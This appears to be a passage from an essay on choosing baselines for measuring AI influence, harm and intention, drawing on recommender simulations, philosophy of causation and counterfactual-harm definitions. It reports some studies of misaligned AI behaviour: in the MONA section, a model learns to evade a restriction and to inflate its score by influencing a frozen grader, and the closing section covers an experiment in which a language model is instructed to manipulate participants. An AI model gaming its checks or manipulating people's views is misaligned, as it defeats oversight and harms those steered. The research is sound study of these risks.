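The similar results fit the theory, since all three baselines remove the same incentive, but they don't show that the choice of baseline is unimportant. Interests in the simulation change slowly, at a tenth of the rate set for loyalty, so the three substitutes may not have differed much. In the news app, the choice matters because different content suits a calm user and an agitated one. A fairer test would use defaults that lead to very different tastes and check whether the agents then recommend different articles.

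The simulation also can't show whether real people's tastes are stable, because its designers built the drift in. Simulated users never get bored with what they see, so every recommender changes their tastes. Krueger and colleagues stress that their experiments test only whether training makes this built-in drift larger. The simulation can't show whether the drift is harmful either. Farquhar and colleagues score the harm in the barging example but not here, because they don't know which changes in preferences would be desirable.

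### Context swapping

Farquhar and colleagues compared their baselines with context swapping, the method that moves each learner to another copy of the environment at every step. Krueger and colleagues had first tested it on a simple game in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

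Defecting always earns 0.5 more now, but cooperating earns 1 more on the next step. The designers wanted agents that maximized only immediate reward and therefore defected. Ordinary learners defected, but population-based training often produced agents that cooperated. Context swapping mostly fixed this, because the benefit of cooperating went to whichever learner arrived next. With 10 learners and copying at every step, however, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

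Farquhar and colleagues found that swapping failed in the recommender simulation. It slowed learning at first, so interests drifted less, and a shorter experiment would have made the method look effective. Later, the variety of environments made the networks more accurate, and the drift became larger.

The game also provides experimental evidence for Armstrong's worry about variables that change together. Krueger and colleagues trained agents by Q-learning to value only the immediate reward, without any second process. This objective gave the agents no reason to invest in the future by cooperating, but in three of five runs they kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly receives 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects. It doesn't observe its previous move, so it can attribute the difference to its current move.

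### Later tests

*MONA*, which has the same lead author as the path-specific proposal, tested removing incentives in language models in 2025. In one task, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to get around the restriction by coordinating the two steps. Training each step separately prevented this. According to the paper, the method removes only the incentive that training creates, so a model could still behave this way for other reasons.

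The problem returned when the researchers scored the first step by letting a frozen model finish the task. The frozen model didn't change during training, but its decision depended on what the agent had written, so the agent could raise its own score by influencing that decision. This breaks the condition that a filled-in value must not depend on anything the agent's action affects. *MONA* concludes that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when someone carries it out.

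Some newer simulations of recommenders don't need a fixed rule for how tastes change. In *SimUSER* (2025), language models play the users. In one experiment, 50 of them browsed a film site that recommended only action and horror, then rated 500 randomly selected films. They tended to rate action and horror higher, especially after browsing more than 20 pages, and to rate very different genres lower. The site wasn't optimized to change anyone's tastes, so if people respond the same way, their tastes in film are not stable in the sense that Farquhar and colleagues require.

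It is uncertain whether people come to like what they see often. *SimUSER* calls for further validation with other datasets, and language models may have learned this idea from their training text. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) similarly warns that recommender simulations let researchers explore counterfactual scenarios but rest on assumptions that may not hold outside the simulation.

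## Influence, harm and intention as judgments relative to a contrast

In the recommender simulation, the final interests of an accurate network's users differed a lot from their initial interests, but less from the interests that random articles would have given them. Anyone who says that the network influenced its users has to pick one of these comparisons, as does anyone who says that a system harmed its users or meant to change them.

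### Causes and their alternatives

Some philosophers think every causal claim involves a comparison of this kind. On their view, "the news app agitated this user" is short for something like "showing politics rather than sports made this user agitated rather than calm". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, Christopher Hitchcock's work in the 1990s led to the view that a cause needs an alternative, and Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2005 that the effect needs one too. Hitchcock's *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims* (1996) is partly about emphasis. People accept that Socrates's drinking *hemlock* at dusk caused his death, but not that his drinking hemlock *at dusk* did, because moving the stress changes the alternative from another drink to another time.

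In Schaffer's version, the full claim is that $c$ rather than $c^*$ causes $e$ rather than $e^*$. It is true, roughly, if $e^*$ would have occurred had $c^*$ occurred. Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, defends this with several examples, including one of Hitchcock's about a railway switch. One setting sends the train down a broken track to disaster, "local" sends it slowly to the station, and "express" sends it there quickly. Someone sets the switch to local and the passengers arrive. The argument then runs as follows:

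1. "Setting the switch to local caused the passengers to arrive" sounds right to someone who feared the broken track and wrong to someone who expected the express, though both agree about what happened.
2. They differ over whether the sentence is true, and not only over whether it is worth saying.
3. Naming the alternative removes the difference. Local rather than broken caused the arrival, and local rather than express did not.
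4. The best explanation is that the sentence leaves out alternatives, which the conversation has to supply.

The second step is the contested one. David Lewis and others held that the sentence is true in both conversations but irrelevant in one. Schaffer replies that an irrelevant truth doesn't usually sound false. If a madman keeps repeating that the earth is round, nobody is tempted to deny it. But people do deny that a tennis player's tension caused him to serve, while agreeing that it caused him to serve awkwardly. Adding "I don't mean that it was the only factor" doesn't make the denied claim more acceptable.

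Montminy and Russo (2015) object in *A Defense of Causal Invariantism* that whether $c$ causes $e$ doesn't depend on who is asking or what they compare. They agree that causes make a difference, but they think the world fixes which alternatives are relevant. On their account, $c$ causes $e$ if at least one relevant alternative to $c$ would have led to something significantly different from $e$. They also argue that some of Schaffer's examples change the facts of the case as well as the conversational context. In one, a dog bites off a terrorist's right forefinger, so he detonates his bomb with the left. The bite doesn't seem to cause the explosion. It does seem to if we add that the dog was supposed to bite off his head, but that detail changes what could easily have happened.

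The contrastive view has a good answer to the worry about objectivity. Once someone has stated the alternatives, what would have happened under them doesn't depend on anyone's interests. In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) similarly objects to the word "the" in "the causal relation", but not to calling causal relations objective.

Montminy and Russo's account may be enough for a yes-or-no question. Like the test for a control incentive, it needs only one alternative that makes a difference. But it can't be used to measure how much the app changed its user, because that depends on the baseline. The contrastive view is more useful for that question, whichever account is right about the word "cause".

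The contrast has to be specific, though. *Causation and contrast classes* (Northcott, 2008) allows a whole class of alternatives to the cause, but concludes that causation is well defined only if all of them, or none, lead to the contrasting effect. Suppose an auditor asks whether the app agitated a user by showing politics rather than "something else". If sports would have left the user calm but a quiz would also have agitated them, the question has no answer on this account. We can't count on a conversation to supply better alternatives either. Schaffer admits that he doesn't know how a conversation supplies separate alternatives for the cause and the effect.

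### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn a comparison of this kind into a measure of harm. They start from a standard philosophical account, which says that an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a default action, $\bar a$, chosen for the question at hand. If an agent took action $a$ in circumstances $x$ and the outcome was $y$, the harm is

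$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $U$ is the utility of the affected person, which may be unrelated to the agent's goals. To calculate the harm, we use what actually happened to learn about this person, work out what the default would probably have led to, and count only cases where the default would have been better. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. The expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

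Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so an agent that looks only at survival rates is indifferent between them. But treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered without it, which treatment 1 never does. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm of treatment 2 compared with no treatment is $0.5\times0.2=0.1$.

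Richens and colleagues model recovery without treatment, resistance to treatment 1 and allergy to treatment 2 as independent traits, so we can work out the harm of each option under every default:

| What the doctor does | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

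The harm to a single patient can depend on the default even when the medical facts are the same. Suppose a patient received no treatment and died. If no treatment is the default, the harm is zero. If treatment 1 is the standard of care and therefore the default, the harm is 0.6, because treatment 1 would have saved 60% of the patients who die untreated.

The default also affects what an agent that tries to avoid harm will choose. Richens and colleagues propose that such an agent maximise $U-\lambda h$, where $\lambda$ is the weight it gives to harm. For any positive $\lambda$, an agent choosing between the two treatments picks treatment 1 if the default is no treatment and treatment 2 if the default is treatment 2.

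In another of their examples, Alice has invested \$80 and expects a return of \$100, with a standard deviation of \$100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a certain \$10 to the return, or cancel the investment and refund her \$80. An assistant that penalises variance either multiplies the investment or cancels it, and never takes the free \$10. An assistant that penalises harm, with leaving the investment alone as the default, takes the \$10 once $\lambda$ is above about 12. This result depends on the default too. If cancelling were the default, even adding the \$10 would risk harm, because the market might fall and leave Alice with less than \$80. With $\lambda=15$, the assistant would then cancel.

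### What the excluded paths carry

Sometimes we want to know about harm along certain paths only. Richens and colleagues give a version for this, which differs from Pearl's usual construction in what it does with the other paths. Let $g$ be the set of edges that count. They replace each equation with

$$f_i^{g}=f_i\big(pa_i(g)^*,\ pa_i(\bar g),\ e\big),$$

where $e$ is the background setting. Parents on the edges in $g$ take the values they would have had under the default action. All other parents keep the values they actually had. In Pearl's construction, with the default as the reference, it is the excluded parents that take default values.

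Clicks don't measure what is good for a user, so suppose that the well-being of a news-app user is as follows:

| | Calm | Agitated |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 6 | 5 |
| Politics | 8 | 2 |

This user finds politics worthwhile when calm and miserable when agitated. The app showed politics, which agitated the user and left them at 2. The default is sports, which would have left them calm and at 6, so the total harm is 4. To find the harm that politics did directly, we exclude the path through mood:

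| Convention | Mood held at | Comparison | Direct effect of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | agitated, as it was | politics 2, sports 5 | harm of 3 |
| Pearl, with sports as reference | calm, as under the default | politics 8, sports 6 | benefit of 2 |

These are the total and pure direct effects from the discussion of mediation. Richens and colleagues condition on what happened, so they use the actual action as the reference for the excluded paths, though they still measure harm against the default.

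The right convention depends on the purpose. Someone who was agitated during the session and complains about it wants to know whether different content would have been better for them in that state. A path-specific objective should instead use a mood that the agent didn't produce. So the formula for path-specific harm suits a judgment after the event, but copying it into a path-specific objective would be a mistake.

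### A default level of utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm with a default level of utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person's utility in the actual outcome is below the default level.
- Taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

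The second condition contains the same double contrast as Schaffer's account. "Caused" has a technical meaning that allows the analyst to hold other variables at their actual values while changing the action. The default level can depend on the context, and Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that choosing it is complicated.

They make three objections to the approach of Richens and colleagues. It relies on whether the outcome would have occurred without the action, a test known to fail when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. It seems to assume that the default is what the agent ought to do, so a standard treatment that unexpectedly injured a patient would count as harmless. And it adds path-specific harm to handle difficult cases but gives no rule for when to use it.

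Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison. An action does no harm compared with itself, just as a drug has no effect compared with itself, but this doesn't make the action harmless. If guidelines prescribe treatment 2 and a patient dies of an allergic reaction to it, Richens and colleagues would still compare treatment 2 with no treatment to find out what the drug did. They also accept that the definition doesn't determine which paths to use. Researchers who estimate treatment effects also have to choose a baseline and a set of paths.

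I find the reply convincing on the allergic patient, but it makes the answer depend on how someone reads the question. A default level of utility does better in one respect. Suppose an app shows sports to a contented user who would have been delighted by a documentary. If showing the documentary is the default action, the app harmed the user. With contentment as the default level of utility, it only failed to please them further, which seems right.

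In other cases a fixed level gives odd results. Suppose the default level is survival. Of all patients given treatment 1, 16% die but would have been saved by treatment 2. Because they fall below the default level and treatment 2 would have kept them alive, the definition by Beckers and colleagues implies that treatment 1 harmed them, although none of them would have lived untreated. Richens and colleagues say that doctors would normally call treatment 1 less effective for these patients, not harmful. If treatment 2 had never been invented, the definition would count none of them as harmed. A default level therefore doesn't remove the need to choose which alternative actions to consider.

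Using a level as the default can also miss a harm that someone else repairs. Alice steals money from Bob, and a colleague who feels sorry for him replaces it. If the default is the sum Bob started with, he ends up at the default and the theft counts as harming nobody. Richens et al. would leave out the path through the colleague's gift and count the stolen amount as direct harm.

### Intention and the options considered

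The recommender that shows everyone the outrage feed gives many of them a taste for outrage, but this doesn't tell us whether it intended to. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) define intention in terms of what an agent would do if an effect were guaranteed anyway. Suppose someone drives to a shop to buy milk. If the milk were going to appear in the fridge regardless, the driver would stay at home, so getting milk was a reason for the trip. The driver would still go if the tyres were going to wear down anyway, so wearing them down was not a reason for the trip.

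For an action $a$, a single effect $Z$ and a reference set $R$ of alternative actions, the central condition is

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a)]\le\max_{b\in R}\,\mathbb{E}[U(b,Z(a))].$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its action $a$, and the right side is the most it could expect from an alternative if $Z$ still took the value that $a$ would have given it. $U$ is now the agent's own utility, and the expectations use the agent's beliefs. The full definition can hold several effects fixed together, provided none is superfluous. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) adapts the idea to the policies of AI agents, using influence diagrams of the kind described in the first section.

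In the news app, politics agitates the user and gets 9 clicks, while sports gets 5, or 3 if the user is already agitated. Suppose the app also has a gossip feed that leaves users calm and gets 6 clicks, but would get 10 from a user who was already agitated.

| Options in the reference set | Best alternative if the user is agitated anyway | Did the app intend to agitate the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 3 clicks | no, because politics earns more |
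| Sports and gossip | 10 clicks | yes, because it would have switched to gossip |

The app behaves the same way in both rows. If gossip is on the list, agitation was part of the reason for choosing politics, because it is the only thing politics provides that gossip lacks. If sports is the only alternative, the app would show politics whether or not it had to agitate the user itself, so the agitation counts as a side effect. For a single alternative, the condition is that the direct effect of the action, with the mediator at its actual value, is zero or negative. That effect is $9-3=6$ clicks against sports and $9-10=-1$ against gossip.

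The agent has a control incentive in both cases, because politics would earn only 4 clicks from a user with the mood that sports produces. The incentive test depends on whether the agent gains from the effect, while the intention test depends on whether it would still choose the action if it didn't have to produce the effect.

A company that wanted to clear its app could therefore submit a short list of alternatives. The fairest list is probably every option that the app could have taken and whose results it could predict. If the app did not predict that agitated users like gossip, its own estimate for gossip would be lower, and the test might clear the app even with gossip on the list.

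### Failing to act

Omissions are difficult for all of these accounts, because there are always many things that an agent didn't do. Suppose a gardener naps instead of watering the plants, and they die. They would have lived if the gardener had watered them, but also if the Queen had, and hardly anyone would say that she killed them. Philosophers also disagree about whether omissions are causes. Hitchcock (2007) lists Lewis and Schaffer among those who have argued that they are, and Helen Beebee among those who have argued that they aren't.

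The simple counterfactual test gives the same result for the gardener and the Queen. The contrastive view can distinguish them only if watering is a serious alternative for the gardener but not for the Queen. Montminy and Russo use norms to decide this, including norms about what usually happens, how things are supposed to function and what people owe each other.

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action. In one case, Alice doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have liked. If the default is that she keeps them, the harm is zero. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is handing them over, and refusing harms him by the full value of the clubs. Similarly, a doctor who leaves a patient untreated does harm but a passing stranger doesn't, because treating the patient is the default only for the doctor.

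A default level of utility handles the simple gift just as well, by setting the level at Bob's having no clubs, but it has trouble when a second person is involved. Suppose Eve will rob Bob unless she sees him holding a golf club. Eve's robbery should count as a harm, so the default level must be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But Alice could have prevented the robbery by giving Bob her clubs, so by this standard she harmed him too, even if she knew nothing about Eve. Default actions avoid this result because Alice and Eve can each have a different default.

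Suppose an election result has upset a user before they open the news app. The app shows sports, as it always does, and the user stays agitated, with a well-being of 5. A short breathing exercise before the sports would have calmed them and raised their well-being to 6. The app did no harm if the default action is to show the usual sports feed, but 1 point of harm if the default is to help distressed users, as a duty would require. If we instead use a default level of well-being, set at 6, the app harmed the user, and so did every other app on the phone that could have offered the exercise. This is a strong reason to prefer default actions when several systems could have helped, since they let us say which one was supposed to help.

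### "A rival would have done the same"

A company accused of agitating its users might reply that a rival would have done so anyway. The company could mean that its users would have gone to the rival if it had not shown them agitating content, or that any other company in its position would have shown the same content.

If it means that the user would have gone elsewhere, the claim is about what would have happened under the default. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done it. The total harm is zero because Bob would have lost the clubs either way. To calculate the direct harm, they exclude the path from Alice's action to Eve's and hold Eve's behavior at what she actually did, which was nothing. Bob would then have kept his clubs if Alice hadn't robbed him, so the direct harm is 1. Pearl's convention, with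 Alice leaving Bob alone as the reference, would hold Eve's behavior at what she would have done under the default, which is rob Bob. Bob then loses the clubs whatever Alice does, so the direct effect is zero, which supports Alice's excuse that he would have lost them anyway.

The news app works the same way. Suppose the user, if shown sports, would have opened a rival app and seen politics there. The total harm is then $2-2=0$. If we hold fixed that the user stayed, sports would have left them calm and at 6, so the direct harm is $6-2=4$.

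Excluding the rival isn't always right. In one case, a thief takes \$1 from Bob and so prevents a more skilful thief from taking \$2. In another, someone shoots a captive whom a torturer is about to kill slowly. Both cases have the same causal structure, with a direct harm of 1 and a total harm of zero. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob, but they might well say that the shooter didn't harm the captive. Richens and colleagues conclude that direct harm is the relevant measure for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because the shooter acted to prevent the torture. The equations don't distinguish the two cases, so the reason for acting has to come from outside the calculation.

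Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, the thief did harm, and we don't have to choose a path to reach that verdict, because we can hold the second thief fixed at what he actually did. Richens and colleagues object that holding such facts fixed counts too many people as having done harm. In their example, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, another sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. If we hold this other sharpshooter fixed at his actual inaction, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, even though any real attempt would have failed because it would have drawn fire.

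The intention test can sometimes show whether a company believed its own excuse. Suppose the company had expected a rival's notifications to agitate the user whatever its own app showed. Gossip would then have earned 10 clicks and politics 9. A company that knew these figures and wanted to maximise clicks would have shown gossip. Its choice of politics therefore suggests that it expected to have to agitate the user itself.

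If the company means that anyone in its position would have shown politics, it is proposing industry practice as the default action. Its harm is then zero by definition, because it did what the default specifies. The company's argument therefore depends on whether industry practice is a suitable default.

### Whether norms can supply the default

Norms seem to strongly influence which contrast people use in everyday causal judgments. In Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock's account, a causal model comes with a ranking of situations from more to less normal, and people prefer to compare what happened with something at least as normal. A world in which the gardener waters the plants is more normal than the actual one, while a world in which the Queen waters them is less normal. Montminy and Russo, who draw on this work, argue that the norms reflect general human interests, so a speaker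 can't change what caused the plants to die by changing the subject.

Using norms in this way to decide what caused something is not circular. But it is circular to call an action permissible when it does no harm, measure harm from a default, and then define the default as whatever is permissible. In the news app, suppose a regulator forbids any content that leaves the user worse off than the normal content would. If sports is normal, politics does 4 points of harm and is forbidden. If politics is normal, neither politics nor sports does harm, so both are allowed. Whichever content is normal passes the test, because its harm is measured against itself.

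The regulator can avoid the circularity by taking the norm from somewhere else. Bob's payment gives him a claim to the golf clubs before anyone calculates harm, and a clinical guideline can rest on trials and professional agreement. The harm calculation then adds a measure of how much worse off the person is because someone broke the norm, but it can't establish whether the norm was a good one. Statistical norms also avoid the circularity, but using them excuses any harm that is common enough, as in the example of an industry that shows a lot of politics in the discussion of default policies.

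When the norm itself is under review, it can't be the default. This is why Richens and colleagues compare the guideline's drug with no treatment when they ask what the drug does to people. A platform defending its standard feed would have to compare it with a different feed or with no feed, and justify that choice. If people can't agree on one default, an investigator can report the harm under several. In the table of treatments, treatment 1 does less harm than treatment 2 if the default is either no treatment or treatment 1. The order reverses only if the default is treatment 2, and a doctor who chose that default would have to justify it without relying on the result.

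## Measuring influence on people against a baseline

Suppose that 50% of people support a policy. In an invented experiment, researchers divide them at random into three groups and ask about the policy again a month later. Support is now 53% among people the researchers left alone, 56% among those who read a neutral text, and 60% among those who discussed the policy with an AI that argued for it. The AI's influence is 10, 7 or 4 points, depending on the baseline:

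| Baseline | Influence | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Support before the experiment | 10 points | How far did opinion move among people who talked to the AI? |
| No contact | 7 points | How much support did the conversations produce? |
| Neutral text | 4 points | What did the conversations add to reading about the policy? |

Of the 10 points, 3 would have come anyway, perhaps because of the news. A government deciding whether to allow such conversations needs the 7-point figure, and a campaign choosing between a chatbot and a leaflet needs the 4-point figure. Those 4 points may still include the effect of information, because the AI may have passed on facts that the text left out. They also depend on what the text said. If it had argued for the policy and raised support to 59%, the AI's influence would be only 1 point, although its conversations would have had the same result.

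### Tastes under a different recommender

A platform can't observe the same users under two recommenders at once, and it shouldn't have to harm users to test whether a recommender is safe. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use records of past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed.

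They represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and an item as a vector $x$, so that the user's engagement with the item is $u_t^{\top}x$. The platform records which list of items it showed and which item the user chose, but it never sees the preferences. To connect the two, Carroll and colleagues assume that users are more likely to choose items that suit them:

$$P(x\mid s,u)\propto P(s=x)\,e^{\beta x^{\top}u}.$$

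Here $P(s=x)$ is how common the item is in the list $s$, and $\beta$ sets how predictably the user chooses. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their past lists and choices. The formula turns this estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices. The network learns from data how tastes change, whereas Krueger and colleagues wrote that rule themselves in their simulation.

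To test a new recommender, the designer shows its list to a simulated user, samples a choice, adds it to the user's history and repeats. The designer then compares the predicted preferences with "safe shifts", changes the designer has decided to trust. Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences the user would develop with a random recommender, which they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, natural shifts would be those of someone who could take in all available content and fully control how their preferences developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues use random lists instead.

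For a recommender $\pi$, the penalty depends on

$$D=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\pi}-(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{safe}\big].$$

One way to measure a recommender's influence is to compare how well the items users chose suit their actual preferences with how well those items would suit the preferences users would have had under a safe baseline. The recommender's training reward is ordinary engagement plus the engagement that the same items would get under each safe baseline, with a weight for each.

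This resembles a path-specific objective, because part of the reward uses baseline preferences. But users with influenced tastes picked the items in the calculation, so the path through preferences stays open and the recommender has an incentive to interfere with them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system optimized only for the initial preferences would actively try to stop people from changing.

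They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Everyone started near 130°. Users near 80° and 270° chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. Some recommenders looked only one step ahead, while others planned for the long term. With full knowledge of the simulated users, the total scores were:

| Recommender | Engagement under actual preferences | Under initial preferences | Under random-feed preferences |
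|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but only by giving people tastes for items they would not have valued at all at the start. Adding the penalty kept users close to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, though the long-term recommender lost 30%.

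The two baselines also give different values for how much the unpenalised recommender changed people. $D$ is 7.57 compared with initial preferences and 8.58 compared with the random feed, which itself moved users in the opposite direction from the recommender. For the penalised long-term recommender, $D$ is $-0.93$ compared with initial preferences. Unlike an ordinary distance, $D$ can be negative, which means that the chosen items would have suited users' initial preferences better than they suited their actual ones.

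A real platform would have only the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues used it both to train and to score the long-term recommenders, the penalised one still ranked higher. But the model estimated that the unpenalised recommender's items would score $1.48$ under random-feed preferences, when the true figure was $-1.83$. A platform could have used the model to identify the worse of the two recommenders, but a rule that approved any recommender with a positive estimated score would have approved the unpenalised one. The researchers also built the simulation so that planning ahead would lead to manipulation, and they note that not every real setting has this property.

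The designers decide what is safe by listing the shifts they trust and choosing the weights, and users have no say in the method as it stands. Carroll and colleagues equate this decision with choosing a baseline for side effects. Because no list is complete, the method also penalises harmless changes that nobody thought to include. If both baselines get the same weight, the penalised long-term recommender scores higher than the unpenalised one only when that weight is above about 0.18.

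### Influence relative to inaction

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence by comparison with an AI that does nothing. They write $\theta_t$ for a person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how the person judges an action, such as preferences, beliefs or emotions. Each state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. The "natural reward evolution" is the distribution of these states over time if the AI always takes a no-op. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if

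$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{noop}).$$

This gives a yes or no answer rather than an amount. In their terms, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy optimal for it influences the person. This definition is broader than that of an instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects, such as the outrage recommender's effect on tastes when the mixed feed counts as inaction.

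They compare several objectives, two of which use the natural evolution as a baseline. The "natural shifts" objective judges each action by the preferences the person would have had without the AI:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{noop})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

The other objective uses the person's actual preferences at each moment but allows only policies that leave the natural evolution unchanged.

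In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He values this at $-100$ at first, but seeing them changes him so that he values it at $+100$. An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment shows him conspiracy theories whenever it has at least three steps, because $-100+100+100$ is positive. The natural shifts objective scores every showing at $-100$, so the AI doesn't show him any.

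Suppose instead that Bob already believes the theories, but would return to his earlier views if the AI did nothing. An AI that uses his initial preferences shows him conspiracies forever. An AI that uses the natural shifts formula shows him one more, because he would enjoy it now even without the AI, and then stops.

The natural evolution doesn't always protect people. Derek dreams of being a poet but won't pursue it without encouragement, and he would hate it if he became one. Without the AI, he would keep his ambition, so an AI following the natural shifts objective encourages him to write, and he ends up miserable. The constrained objective forbids this encouragement because it would change his preferences. But it also forbids an AI from helping people improve their preferences, and in most of the examples the only policy it allows is inaction.

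Carroll and colleagues also try using inaction as a minimum standard. A policy passes if every possible version of the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction. This allows some beneficial influence, but when the versions disagree strongly, as the two Bobs do, only inaction passes. They also show that the same numbers can describe a different scenario in which the influence seems desirable, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone whether it is.

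All of these definitions need a no-op, and Carroll and colleagues argue that designers should be more cautious about influence where a no-op is especially hard to define.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change what people want and propose limits on how much. Their bounded-influence constraint compares a system's policy $\pi$ with a reference policy $\pi_0$. The gap between the preferences that the two would produce at time $t$ is

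$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

where $\theta_t$ now stands for the person's preferences and $d$ measures the difference between two average preference states. The constraint permits a system only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B\quad\text{and}\quad\Delta(t)\le\delta_{max}\ \text{for all }t.$$

$B$ is a budget for the whole period, and $\delta_{max}$ is a limit at each step.

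Kanwal and Tran suggest that the reference could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Three learning apps affect a pupil's interest in mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 10, over four weeks. The budget is 6 and the limit at each step is 2.

| App | Interest in weeks 1–4 | Total gap from no intervention (2, 2, 2, 2) | Total gap from a human tutor (3, 4, 5, 6) | Total gap from the market leader (4, 6, 8, 9) |
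|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives answers only | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, permitted | 10, forbidden | 19, forbidden |
| Teaches | 3, 4, 5, 5 | 9, forbidden | 1, permitted | 10, forbidden |
| Works like a compulsive game | 4, 6, 8, 9 | 19, forbidden | 9, forbidden | 0, permitted |

Each reference permits a different app. When the human tutor is the reference, the app that leaves the pupil's interest unchanged uses more of the budget than the compulsive game, because the constraint treats influence below the reference the same as influence above it. A regulator who worries only about excessive influence would need to count just the gaps above the reference.

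It isn't always possible to satisfy several references at once. If $d$ is an ordinary distance, a system's distances from two references must add up to at least the distance between the references. No intervention and the market leader are 19 apart, which is more than twice the budget, so no app can satisfy both. No intervention and the human tutor are 10 apart, and an app halfway between them would satisfy both.

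The formula has some odd consequences. As written, the per-step limit caps the gap from the reference, although Kanwal and Tran intend it to control the speed of change. A system could move someone from 2 points above the reference to 2 points below it in one step without breaking the limit. The budget also counts a change at every step it lasts, so a lasting change uses more of the budget if it happens early. And because the formula compares averages, an app could push half its users to one extreme and half to the other, and the measured gap could still be zero.

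Kanwal and Tran present the constraint as a sketch, with no experiments, and leave open the reference policy, the distance and the size of the budget. They add that a reference without intervention can be the wrong one if people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. Another of their constraints depends on whether the person endorses the result at the end, but this check can't replace the reference, since the system may have shaped the person's judgment too.

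### What the control group received

In experiments with real people, the control group supplies the baseline. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as their support for a policy, how to divide money between two funds, or which of two supplements they preferred. Those in two of the conditions then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with an AI that had a hidden goal of pushing them towards one side. In the "explicit steering" condition, the researchers told the AI to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the "non-explicit steering" condition, they gave it the goal without telling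 it to manipulate, and instructed it not to deceive or invent misinformation.

The control group had no contact with the AI and instead turned over six fixed information cards, which were also one-sided. For a policy, the cards gave arguments for only one position. For the funds and supplements, three cards praised one option and three criticised the other. The comparison therefore measures what a conversation with a one-sided AI adds to reading one-sided material. It doesn't measure the AI's influence compared with reading nothing or reading a balanced text.

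Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. In finance, 316 people in the explicit condition strengthened their initial view and 328 did not, compared with 99 and 489 in the control group. The odds ratio is $(316/328)/(99/489)$, or about 4.8. A view counted as strengthened if it moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. These are the percentages for people who started out neutral or already leaning towards the promoted side, with odds ratios in brackets:

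| Subject | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Finance | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Health | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |

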